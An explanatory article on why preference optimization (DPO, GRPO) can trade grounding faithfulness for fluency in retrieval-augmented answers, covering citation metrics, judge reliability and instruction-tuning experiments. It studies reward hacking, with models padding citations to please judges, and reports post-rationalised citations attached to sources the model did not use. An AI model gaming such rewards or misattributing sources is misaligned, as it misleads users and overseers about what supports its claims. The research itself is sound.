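# Why preference optimization can trade grounding faithfulness for fluency and rule compliance

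## Grounded answers, preference tuning and how the two can conflict

In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which answers from them and usually cites them. Search engines and assistants now work this way. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) note in *Copying Is Not Grounding* that the answers often state things the documents do not support. Many of the same models have also gone through preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that people, a reward model or an AI judge rate above alternatives. People tend to like answers that read well and follow instructions, but a rater may never check whether the documents support every sentence.

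In an invented example, a railway company gives its assistant section 7 of its ticket rules, which reads: "Passengers may return an unused advance ticket up to 24 hours before departure. The company refunds the price less a fee of €10." The company also tells the assistant to use a friendly tone, numbered steps and a citation. A customer asks about refunds. One answer is: "Return of an unused advance ticket is possible up to 24 hours before departure. The refund is the price less €10 (section 7)." Another follows the tone and format instructions more closely but promises payment within five working days, which section 7 does not mention: "Good news, you can get your money back! (1) Return your ticket at least 24 hours before your train leaves. (2) We'll refund the price minus a €10 fee, and the money will reach your account within five working days (section 7)."

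The passage from the rules is the *context*, meaning the documents or passages that the model receives with the question. *Grounding faithfulness* (faithfulness for short) is the degree to which an answer says only what the context supports, without distorting it, whether or not the context is true. The stiff answer is fully faithful, and the smoother one is unfaithful because of a single clause. *Factuality* is agreement with the world, and an answer can be factual without being faithful, or the reverse. If the company does pay within five days, the clause is true but still unfaithful. The stiff answer would be faithful but false if the fee went up to €15 last week and nobody updated the rules.

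*Attribution* means linking a statement to a source that is meant to support it, usually with a citation. The smoother answer attributes the five days to section 7, which does not mention them. It is still the better answer on *fluency*, which is how natural and readable an answer is regardless of support, and on *rule compliance*, which is how well it follows instructions, format requirements, and policy or safety norms.

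Researchers define faithfulness in slightly different ways. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, separates contradiction (for example, the answer gives a dose that the context contradicts) from unsupported addition (the answer makes a clinical claim that goes beyond the context). It does not count omissions and refusals as failures, because they contain nothing invented. This definition is reasonable, but it has the awkward consequence that a model can be perfectly faithful by saying very little.

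Claims that are true but absent from the document are harder to classify. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) sorts sentences into classes that include explicitly supported, implicitly supported, contradicting and fabricated, and it calls a sentence fabricated only if neither the document nor outside knowledge supports it. A correct claim about five working days would therefore not count as fabricated. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) called such content "factual hallucination" and accepted it where it improved a summary. Under the definition used here, it is still unfaithful because a reader cannot check it against the context.

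Maynez and colleagues asked trained annotators to read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. The annotators found hallucinated content in more than 70% of the summaries, and over 90% of the hallucinations that added outside information were wrong. The systems that wrote the summaries had learned by imitating reference summaries, without any preference tuning. Unfaithful answers can therefore occur without preference tuning, so showing that it did harm requires comparing the same model before and after tuning.

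(Faithfulness has another meaning in research on reasoning models. There, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) explains, it means that a model's stated reasoning matches the process that produced its answer. That is a different subject.)

### From example answers to preferences

Developers usually begin with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers without comparing them to alternatives. If the examples contain unsupported claims or decorative citations, the model learns to produce those too.

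Preference optimization adds comparisons between answers to the training. It uses *preference pairs*, each consisting of two answers to one prompt, with one labelled chosen and the other rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the classic procedure. The supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model writes pairs of answers, people pick the better answer in each pair, and developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, which scores answers as a stand-in for human preference. The reward model is often the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn higher scores.

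Preference labels can also come from an *AI judge*, a language model prompted to score or compare answers. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* of a course on this kind of training that most pairs in recent use are labeled by a strong model. *FinRegQA-EU* (Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists known biases in such judges toward whichever answer comes first, longer answers and the judge's own writing.

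To turn choices into numbers, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, including any context; y₁ and y₂ are two answers; r(x, y) is the reward, a number for how good raters find answer y to prompt x; exp is the exponential function; and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The probability that a rater prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so if the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. Developers train a reward model by adjusting it until its rewards make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

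The reward could depend on whether the context supports the answer, since the context is part of x. But the reward is a single number. If a rater chose the smoother railway answer for its tone without opening section 7, the number reflects that choice but not the reason for it.

Maximising the reward alone would let the model drift anywhere the score happened to be high, so the standard objective charges for departures from the starting point:

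maximise over π:  E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model being trained, which assigns probability π(y | x) to answer y given prompt x. E is the average over training prompts and the answers π generates for them. π_ref is the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from the start of this training, normally the SFT model. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the answers π generates. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The positive number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

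This objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the objective by β, flipping its sign and merging the two terms turns the task into minimising the average of log[π / (π_ref · exp(r/β))]. When the denominator is divided by Z(x) to make it a probability distribution, this average becomes a Kullback–Leibler divergence plus a term that does not depend on π. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals the normalised denominator. The best model is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward, and a smaller β makes this scaling stronger.

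### DPO and GRPO

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) uses this solution to skip the separate reward model. Solving the last equation for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. What remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly on preference pairs:

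L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π_θ(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)))]

π_θ is the model in training, with adjustable parameters θ; y⁺ is the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one; and E is now the average over the pairs in the data. Each training step raises the probability of y⁺ relative to y⁻, with most weight on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. The loss depends on the margin alone. As Lambert points out, it can fall while the chosen answer itself becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer loses ground faster. DPO is still in use: Lambert names Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 among recent models trained with it or a close relative, though he regards it as a route to a good model and not to the best one.

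*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, works on fresh answers instead of a fixed set of pairs. For each prompt the model writes a group of G answers. A reward model, an AI judge or a fixed rule scores them, and so can a *support checker*, a model that estimates whether a passage supports a given statement. Each answer then receives an advantage:

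A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where r_i is the score of answer i and std is the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so, by maximising

J = E[(1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t {min(ρ_it A_i, clip(ρ_it, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β KL_it}]

The sums run over the answers i and over the tokens t (words or pieces of words) in each, and |y_i| is the number of tokens in answer i. ρ_it is the probability that the current model gives to a token, divided by the probability it had when the model wrote the answer. The clip function keeps that ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is small, which removes the incentive to change the model very much on one batch. KL_it is a token-by-token estimate of the divergence from the reference model. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 answers per question and set β to 0.04. An older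 method, PPO, needs a second network to estimate how good an answer is expected to be. GRPO doesn't, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, because it compares each answer with the others sampled for the same question.

Two features of the advantage matter for grounding. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the score differences, so if a judge gives two railway answers 8.1 and 8.0, the push is as strong as if it had given them 9 and 2. Every token in an answer also shares one advantage, so training makes the sentence about five working days more or less likely along with the rest of its answer. Pham and colleagues address this second problem by scoring sentences separately (see "When a faithfulness reward teaches copying").

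The abbreviation GRPO refers to two different methods. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) use it for a variant of DPO that sorts preference pairs into groups, by type of rater or by topic, and minimises the loss of the worst-performing group. This method doesn't sample groups of answers or compute advantages. Rakhmasari and colleagues also use GRPO in this sense. Elsewhere, it means Group Relative Policy Optimization.

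### What a 70% preference can do

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference model writes only the two railway answers, the supported one with probability 0.6 and the smoother one with probability 0.4. Raters who compare them pick the smoother one 70% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

At β = 1, the optimum multiplies the smoother answer's probability of 0.4 by exp(0.85), which is 0.7/0.3 or about 2.33, and leaves the supported answer's 0.6 unchanged. The resulting weights are 0.93 and 0.6, which give the smoother answer a probability of about 61%. This is below the raters' 70% because the reference model gave the supported answer a higher probability. At β = 0.1, the value that Rakhmasari and colleagues used in all their training runs, the multiplier is 2.33 to the tenth power, or nearly 4,800, and the smoother answer's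 probability rises to over 99.9%. Even a mild preference has a large effect at that setting. If only 55% of raters favoured the smoother answer, the optimum would still produce it 83% of the time.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, prove the general rule that, at the optimum, the odds of one answer over another are the reference model's odds times (a/(1 − a)) to the power 1/β, where a is the share of raters who prefer the first. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start from the same algebra and point out that the distortion arises even when the rewards represent the raters perfectly.

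Real training rarely reaches this optimum. When Chen and colleagues tested open models of the time, such as Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, the tuned models mostly gave the chosen answer the higher probability in fewer than 60% of pairs. On one data set they fell 19 to 59 percentage points short of the ideal. DPO in particular seldom reversed the reference model's ranking of two answers, and the railway example requires such a reversal.

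The loss is part of the reason. If training raised the smoother answer's probability from 40% to 45%, the loss on a pair that labels it as chosen would fall, but the model would still write the supported answer more often. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can get stuck giving the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one when the reference model favours rejected answers strongly enough. It proves that DPO matches the KL-regularised objective only if the optimum gives the chosen answer the higher probability in every pair. In the railway example, this requirement is met for any β below about 2.1.

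The exact solution also assumes that the model can represent any set of probabilities, which real networks cannot do. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) construct a case with three answers and a model so simple that raising the probability of the second-best answer lowers that of the best. If most of the pairs compare the second-best answer with the worst, DPO makes the best answer less likely, and the average reward falls below its level before training, even though every label is correct. The choice of which answers to compare can therefore matter as much as the accuracy of the labels.

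Actual training is not necessarily milder than the formula. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses rewards that mark an answer only as right or wrong. It predicts that with a small β the model cannot reach the ideal distribution, so training drifts towards a model that gives only a few different answers. The 70% calculation shows the direction of the pressure on a model, but experiments are needed to find out how far a given model moves.

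### Three ways the labels could do harm

The remedy depends heavily on why raters preferred the smoother answer, although the calculation does not. There are at least three possible reasons.

Raters may judge tone, layout and completeness without checking whether the context supports the answer. This would lower faithfulness only if the qualities raters like tend to come with unsupported claims. Length could be one such quality, because a longer answer makes more claims, any of which may be unsupported. If this is the cause, chosen and rejected answers of similar length and polish should be about equally faithful, and adding a check on support to the labels should repair most of the harm.

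The labels may instead penalise support. A rater might choose the smoother answer *because* it mentions the five working days, which is what a customer wants to know. Raters might also mark down an answer that admits the documents don't cover the question, or one that repeats a passage they believe is wrong. In these cases, the chosen answers would be less faithful than the rejected ones even if style were equal. More labels of the same kind would make the model less faithful, and improving the writing in the supported answers would not help much.

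The remaining possibility is that raters do care about support but judge it by the number of citations or another quick sign, because counting references is much faster than reading them. Training on such labels encourages *reward hacking*, which means raising a reward score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. The railway assistant would learn to write "section 7" after every clause, including the one about five working days. Rakhmasari and colleagues suspect that their AI judges treated a dense list of references as evidence of grounding. In such cases, the number of citations rises while the share that hold up falls, and only a measure that compares each citation with its source can detect this (see "How support for an answer is measured").

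## How support for an answer is measured

Researchers check in several ways whether sources support an answer, and these can rank the same answers differently. An extended version of the railway example shows how. Suppose the assistant now receives four sections of the company's rules:

- Section 3: "An advance ticket is valid only on the train printed on it."
- Section 7: "Passengers may return an unused advance ticket up to 24 hours before departure. The company refunds the price less a fee of €10."
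- Section 9: "If the company cancels a train, it refunds the full ticket price."
- Section 12: "The company pays refunds to the card used for the purchase."

A customer asks when the company refunds advance tickets and how it pays the money. The assistant's answer has four sentences and five citations:

1. You can return an unused advance ticket up to 24 hours before departure (§7).
2. We refund the price minus a €10 fee to the card you paid with (§7, §12).
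3. The money will arrive within five working days (§12).
4. If we cancel your train, you get the full price back (§3).

Sentences 1 and 2 are sound. No section mentions the five days in sentence 3. Sentence 4 is correct, but it cites section 3 instead of section 9.

### Human judgment

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a test for human raters called *Attributable to Identified Sources* (AIS). A statement s is attributable to a source P if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to P, s". The rater has to interpret s in context. For example, a rater can't check "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is and which moment the sentence refers to.

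Raters first read the output without the source and decide whether they understand it. If they do, they see the source and decide whether it supports everything in the output. Misleading wording, missing context and small changes of detail all count as failures. In the studies by Rashkin and colleagues, five raters judged each output as a whole, so one unsupported phrase was enough to fail it. The railway answer fails as a whole, but two of its four sentences would pass if raters judged each one against the sections it cites.

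The same studies found that text written by people is often unsupported by its source too. Among the news summaries that raters could understand, 54% of those written by journalists were attributable to the article, compared with 99% of those from a system that copied sentences out of it.

### Citation recall and precision

In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) automated the check in a benchmark called ALCE. Its support checker is a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. Let φ(p, s) be 1 if the checker finds that passage p supports sentence s, and 0 otherwise.

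*Citation recall* is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. A sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and φ = 1 for all its cited passages joined together. In the railway answer, only sentences 1 and 2 score 1, so recall is 2/4, or 50%.

*Citation precision* is the share of citations that help support their sentence. A citation c scores 1 if its sentence s has a recall of 1 and c is not irrelevant. c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and the sentence's other citations still support s without it. In sentence 2, neither section is enough alone, but removing either one leaves part of the sentence unsupported, so both citations count. The citation in sentence 1 also counts, so precision is three out of five, or 60%.

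Under this rule, a citation that supports the whole sentence by itself is never irrelevant, even if it is redundant. But a passage that supports only half the sentence counts as irrelevant if another passage supports all of it, although the human raters in the same study gave credit for partial support.

### The share of supported sentences or claims

Other scores are the proportion of statements that a support checker accepts. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch et al., 2024) uses AutoAIS, which checks each sentence against its citations and so resembles ALCE's recall. *Ragas* (Es, James et al., 2023) ignores citations and uses the whole context. It prompts a language model once to break the answer into short statements and again to judge whether each statement can be inferred from the context. The faithfulness score is the number of supported statements divided by the total.

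When the checker compares each sentence with the whole context, three of the four railway sentences pass (75%). Sentence 4 is among them because section 9 supports it, regardless of which section the sentence cites. If the checker works on individual claims instead, sentences 1 and 2 split into two claims each, so five of six claims pass and the same answer scores 83%.

A good reason to check each claim separately is that one sentence often contains several facts with different sources (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025, *LAQuer*). But each claim has to make sense alone before it can be checked, so a word like "they" must first be replaced with what it refers to, such as "consumers".

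Scores with similar names can measure something else. FActScore measures the share of claims that are factual, according to *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024). The evaluation tool DeepEval counts a claim as faithful unless the context contradicts it, so it would accept the five working days. An answer written with no context has nothing to contradict and can therefore score high. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a score of 0.978 for such answers and about 0.90 for answers written from retrieved documents.

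### Citation F1 against a reference list

If an expert has already answered the question, the sources in the expert's answer can serve as a reference list. Let C be the set of sources that the model cites and C* the set on the list. Then

P = |C ∩ C*| / |C|,  R = |C ∩ C*| / |C*|,  F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision (P) is the share of cited sources that are on the list, and recall (R) is the share of the list that the model cites. *Citation F1* is their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high. Rakhmasari and colleagues compute it at two levels, one that requires the right law and one that also requires the right article within it.

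Suppose the railway company's official answer cites sections 7, 9 and 12, and the assistant cites 3, 7 and 12. Precision and recall are both 2/3, so citation F1 is 0.67. This calculation compares only the section numbers, so it needs no AI judge and gives the same result every time, but it cannot detect the invented five days.

(The name has another use. In *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024), citation F1 is the harmonic mean of ALCE's precision and recall, with no reference list. That would be 0.55 here. From here on, citation F1 means the comparison with a reference list unless the text states otherwise.)

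### A shorter answer and a padded one

A short answer keeps only sentence 1 of the original, with its citation. A padded answer keeps all four sentences but gives each three citations, the most ALCE allows. Sentences 1 and 4 cite sections 3, 7 and 9, and sentences 2 and 3 cite sections 7, 9 and 12.

| Measure | Original | Short | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIS, whole answer | fail | pass | fail |
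| ALCE citation recall | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| ALCE citation precision | 60% | 100% | 33% |
| Sentences supported by the context | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Claims supported by the context | 83% | 100% | 83% |
| Citation F1 against the reference list | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

The short answer is perfect on every measure except citation F1, where it comes last. It also leaves out the €10 fee. Padding raises recall because the citations for sentence 4 now include section 9, but it lowers precision because only 4 of the 12 citations contribute any support. The padded answer has the best citation F1 because it cites everything on the reference list and only one extra section. This result depends on the small context. With a whole rulebook, extra citations are more likely to be wrong, and in the experiment by Rakhmasari and colleagues the model that cited most had the lowest citation F1 (see "How judges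 rewarded invented citations in answers on EU financial rules").

If developers used these scores as rewards, citation recall would favour the padded answer, while citation precision would favour the original. A claim that training "improved citations" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which score rose.

### What the scores miss

The most obvious gap in these measures is omissions. Only the reference list penalised the short answer, and even that works only when the missing fact's source is missing too. An assistant can also get nearly perfect ALCE citation scores by copying the top search result and citing it, which is why Gao and colleagues score fluency and correctness as well (see "When a faithfulness reward teaches copying"). An average over citations could be high even when the most important claim has no citation. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*,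 Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) describe an answer about how long a character in the novel *The Choice* was in a coma. It had five citations on the words "novel" and "the choice" and none on "three months".

Distorted emphasis is harder to catch. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, found that models told to stay within their material rarely added new facts but often made the material stronger than it was. "Many job sites prohibit bots" became a flat "no", and "most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". The AIS instructions count this as a failure. An automatic checker may accept it, because the words in the answer and the source are so close. (FaithGap, which comes up in "Source reports that change when the model disagrees", concerns how models report sources they disagree with.)

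A score that ignores which sentence a citation belongs to cannot detect a correct source attached to the wrong claim. Citation F1 would be the same if the assistant shuffled its section numbers at random, and RAGAS doesn't use the section numbers at all. ALCE detects this error, as sentence 4 shows.

*Post-hoc citation* means attaching a source after the model has produced the answer from memory. Gao and colleagues tested this with the 2023 version of ChatGPT, which answered without documents before software added the best-matching passage to each sentence. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, the answers contained almost as many of the expected facts as answers written from documents (38% against 40%), but citation recall was 27% instead of 74%. These citations scored poorly on ALCE because the passages often failed to support what the model had written. If the passages had matched,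 the citations would have received full scores even though the model hadn't used those passages to write the answer.

Models can do the same thing unprompted. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation and estimate that it accounts for up to 57% of citations. They use "citation faithfulness" for whether the model relied on the source it cites. Grounding faithfulness, by contrast, concerns only what the answer states.

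Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control the earlier study lacked. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, answer questions from five passages. They then copied four words of an answer sentence into a passage the sentence had not cited and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman television episode, although the Ledger article was still there.

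Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the passage with the planted words for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims. On a fourth set, based on web pages, it moved for 2.9%. In the control, which left out the planted words, the model essentially never cited that passage. Another version of the test planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage at least once in 79–90% of the new answers, but it did so in 100% without the planted words, so the high rate is not evidence that the words attracted citations.

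The planted words state part of the claim, so a moved citation doesn't prove that the model ignored the original source, but it does show that a few matching words can determine what the model cites. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model with reinforcement learning, using rewards for correct final answers. Two moved their citations about as often as the original model, and one did so slightly more often. There is no sign that rewarding correct answers taught the agents to cite better, though the experiment could have missed effects smaller than about seven percentage points.

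### How reliable the scorers are

Raw agreement between two raters can mislead, because they will agree often by chance if most answers deserve the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha (α) uses the same scale and also works for more than two raters.

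People don't always agree on whether an answer is supported. In the AIS studies, agreement (α) was between 0.69 and 0.79 among trained raters, but only 0.54 to 0.61 between these raters and two of the researchers, who judged more strictly. Gao and colleagues compared ALCE with human judgments and found a κ of 0.70 for citation recall and 0.53 for citation precision.

In that comparison, ChatGPT's citation recall on the ambiguous factual questions was almost the same whether measured by ALCE (75.3%) or by human raters (74.7%). Gao and colleagues then sampled four answers per question and kept the one with the best automatic recall. ALCE's figure rose by 8.6 points, but the human figure rose by only 4.6, so only about half of the apparent gain was real. This gap appeared after merely choosing among four answers, and reinforcement learning optimizes a score far more strongly.

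AI judges can do well when the task is narrow. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026), a judge matched human citation labels on 81% of 200 statements (κ = 0.71). In *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a judge labeled separately whether a cited Chinese law or case exists, whether the report represents it correctly and whether it applies, and its labels agreed closely with an expert's (κ = 0.82). Results were weaker in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), where researchers and an AI judge agreed only 69% of the time on whether the cited sources fully supported a claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researchers had rejected. Such lenient errors are more worrying for training because they reward unsupported statements.

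RAGAS's agreement with human judgment depends heavily on the test. Es and colleagues reported 95% agreement with human annotators, but on an easy task. For each of 50 Wikipedia pages, RAGAS had to pick the more faithful of two answers, one written with access to the page and one without. Mohammadi's pilot of November 2026 used three-part questions, and the source material often covered only some of the parts. He labelled 20 responses by hand for whether they contained any unsupported claim. RAGAS matched his labels on 15 of them, and his own AI judge matched on 19.

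The 15 agreements overstate how well RAGAS performed, because it gave all 20 responses less than a full score, including the five that Mohammadi considered clean. Its κ is therefore zero. The statements it marked as unsupported included advice, arithmetic on figures in the material, and "I don't have that information". Training on this score could therefore penalize a model for admitting that the documents don't cover a question. The pilot is tiny, though, and the only person who labelled the responses also wrote the labelling rules.

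The conclusion can depend on which model judges the responses. Mohammadi compared Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B on the share of question parts that they answered from the material alone or correctly left open. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was also the judge, it scored 0.10 higher than Llama. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same responses, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.02 lower, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

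*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček et al., 2026) tested whether models describe false data less faithfully than true data. On a five-point scale, faithfulness was 0.05 points lower for false data when Kimi K3 was the judge and 0.18 points lower when DeepSeek V4 Pro was. On human-labelled examples not used to tune the judges' prompt, agreement with the human labels (weighted κ) was 0.71 for Kimi and 0.35 for DeepSeek, so the smaller effect is more believable.

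Using several judges does not fully solve the problem. Two of the three judges in the study by Rakhmasari and colleagues agreed on citation quality barely more than chance would predict (α = 0.014). *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that a majority vote among judges with different thresholds still lacks a reference standard, and recommends human-verified labels instead. Those labels should come from the data being evaluated, because *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) found that automatic scorers that do well on one data set may do badly on another, even if trained for the task.

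### How often cited claims check out

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested research agents, which search the web and write reports with citations. For each citation, they checked whether the link works, whether the page is on the topic and whether it supports the claim. For the 11 commercial models, links worked at least 94% of the time and more than 80% of the pages were relevant. But the pages supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the cited claims. Three open models, which often failed to produce a cited report, ranged from 24% to 51%.

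Models supported fewer of their claims when they could search more. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout, so a rater who checked only that a link opened a page on the right topic would miss the decline.

These figures need some care because Onweller and colleagues ran the commercial models in their own agent, not in the companies' research products, and scored the answers strictly. A claim failed if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left the judge uncertain, and a citation at the end of a passage had to support all the uncited sentences before it. ALCE instead gives those uncited sentences a recall of zero. This difference matters because uncited sentences are common. When Slobodkin and colleagues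 prompted a Gemini model in the ALCE style, 27% of the sentences in its long answers had no citation.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two other tests with different results. In DeepResearch Bench, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In DRACO, which uses tasks from the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from DeepResearch Bench, so harder questions are unlikely to explain the whole gap between its results and theirs. Differences in the systems and the scoring probably account for much of it. None of these figures measures whether the cited pages are trustworthy. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark checks the whole chain from the claim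 through the citation and the passage to the reliability of the source.

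## Training for instruction following and the loss of faithfulness to context

Instruction following and faithfulness can conflict under supervised fine-tuning, before a model sees any preference labels. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Dancing in Chains* by training small models on two kinds of data, one after the other, in both orders. Each time, the model lost some of its earlier ability in the second round of training.

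### The two-way experiment

The instruction data consisted of about 257,000 open-ended requests with answers, taken from public collections such as Dolly and ShareGPT. Wu and colleagues removed the examples that came with a document, so the model got no practice answering from one in this data. The grounded data came from three sets: Natural Questions, where the model copies a short answer out of retrieved passages; MS MARCO, where it answers in full sentences; and CNN/Daily Mail, where it summarises news articles. Answers averaged 305 tokens in the instruction data but only 6, 23 and 76 tokens in the three grounded sets. Wu and colleagues used three more grounded sets only for testing.

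The prompts for the grounded tasks included an instruction not to add information beyond the passages, so a model that got better at following instructions should have become more faithful, not less.

When the answer was supposed to be copied from the passages, it scored 1 for faithfulness if it appeared there word for word and 0 otherwise. For full-sentence answers and summaries, a support checker compared each sentence with every sentence in the context and kept the best match. GPT-4 rated instruction following on separate, open-ended requests, and the researchers rescaled its ratings to run from 0 to 1. Its prompt listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria, so this score measures general quality more than rule compliance. The score also leaves out safety norms, which can override a source (see "Source reports that change when the model disagrees").

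In the first training order, LLaMA-7B trained on the grounded tasks and then on the instruction data. Its instruction-following score rose from 0.30 to 0.74, while the faithfulness of its full-sentence answers and summaries fell by a third, from 0.82 to 0.55. The faithfulness of copied answers fell only slightly. For the longer answers, overlap with the reference answers barely changed (0.34 to 0.32), so a developer who tracked only that score would have missed the drop in faithfulness.

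One test document explained how to draw a spider web. After the grounded training, the model wrote a very short but faithful summary that said to draw a cross, then a spider with eight legs. After the instruction training, it left out the drawing steps, described the text as a simple tutorial, and added, "It is a great way to practice your drawing skills," which the document does not claim.

The experiment in the reverse order started with Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B already fine-tuned on ShareGPT conversations. Training on the grounded tasks lowered its instruction-following score from 0.79 to 0.49. When asked for a sentence describing a baby duck, the original Vicuna wrote of "a fluffy, downy creature with a round body and webbed feet". The retrained model wrote of "a young duck that has not yet developed its full adult plumage", which is correct but reads like a dictionary definition.

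Vicuna's faithfulness rose from 0.43 to 0.82 on longer answers and from 0.10 to 0.92 on copied ones. The second increase exaggerates the improvement because the original Vicuna didn't follow the prompt format well and the word-for-word test gives zero to supported answers that are worded differently.

Answer length accounts for a good part of these losses, but not all of them. Longer answers have more room for unsupported claims, and short ones tend to look less helpful. In the first order, faithfulness fell substantially even among answers no longer than the reference, although it fell further among those more than 100 tokens longer. In the reverse order, the instruction-following score dropped by 36.8% on a random sample of requests, but by 22.0% on requests where the answer's length had hardly changed.

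### Why the two kinds of data pull apart

A request for a poem or travel tips comes with no source document, so the model answers from memory, and a richer answer usually counts as better. A good summary leaves out details that aren't in its source. A railway assistant trained only on open-ended requests would learn that adding "five working days" from memory is helpful. One trained only on grounded tasks would stop after the €10 fee, but it might also answer a request for a friendly letter with one dry line.

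Adding documents to the instruction data does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on general instruction data, some of which includes documents. They measured *context reliance*, how often a model gives the context's answer when the context contradicts what the model learned in pretraining. This measure is narrower than faithfulness because it doesn't count unsupported additions to an otherwise correct answer.

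On one data set, Llama 2's context reliance rose from 30% to 60% early in fine-tuning and then fell to about 35%, while its scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. The same rise and fall appeared when the instruction contradicted what the model had memorized, so relying less on context also meant failing to follow the instruction. In one test, the model was told to finish "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy", but it increasingly wrote the familiar "fonder".

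Goyal and colleagues then looked for the training examples that caused the fall in context reliance. Removing facts that overlapped with the test questions did not prevent it, and neither did keeping only examples that came with a context. But when they removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model could predict best without the context, context reliance barely fell during training. An example is a question about which country Lionel Messi plays for, accompanied by an overview of his career. The model can answer from the overview or from memory, and training rewards both equally.

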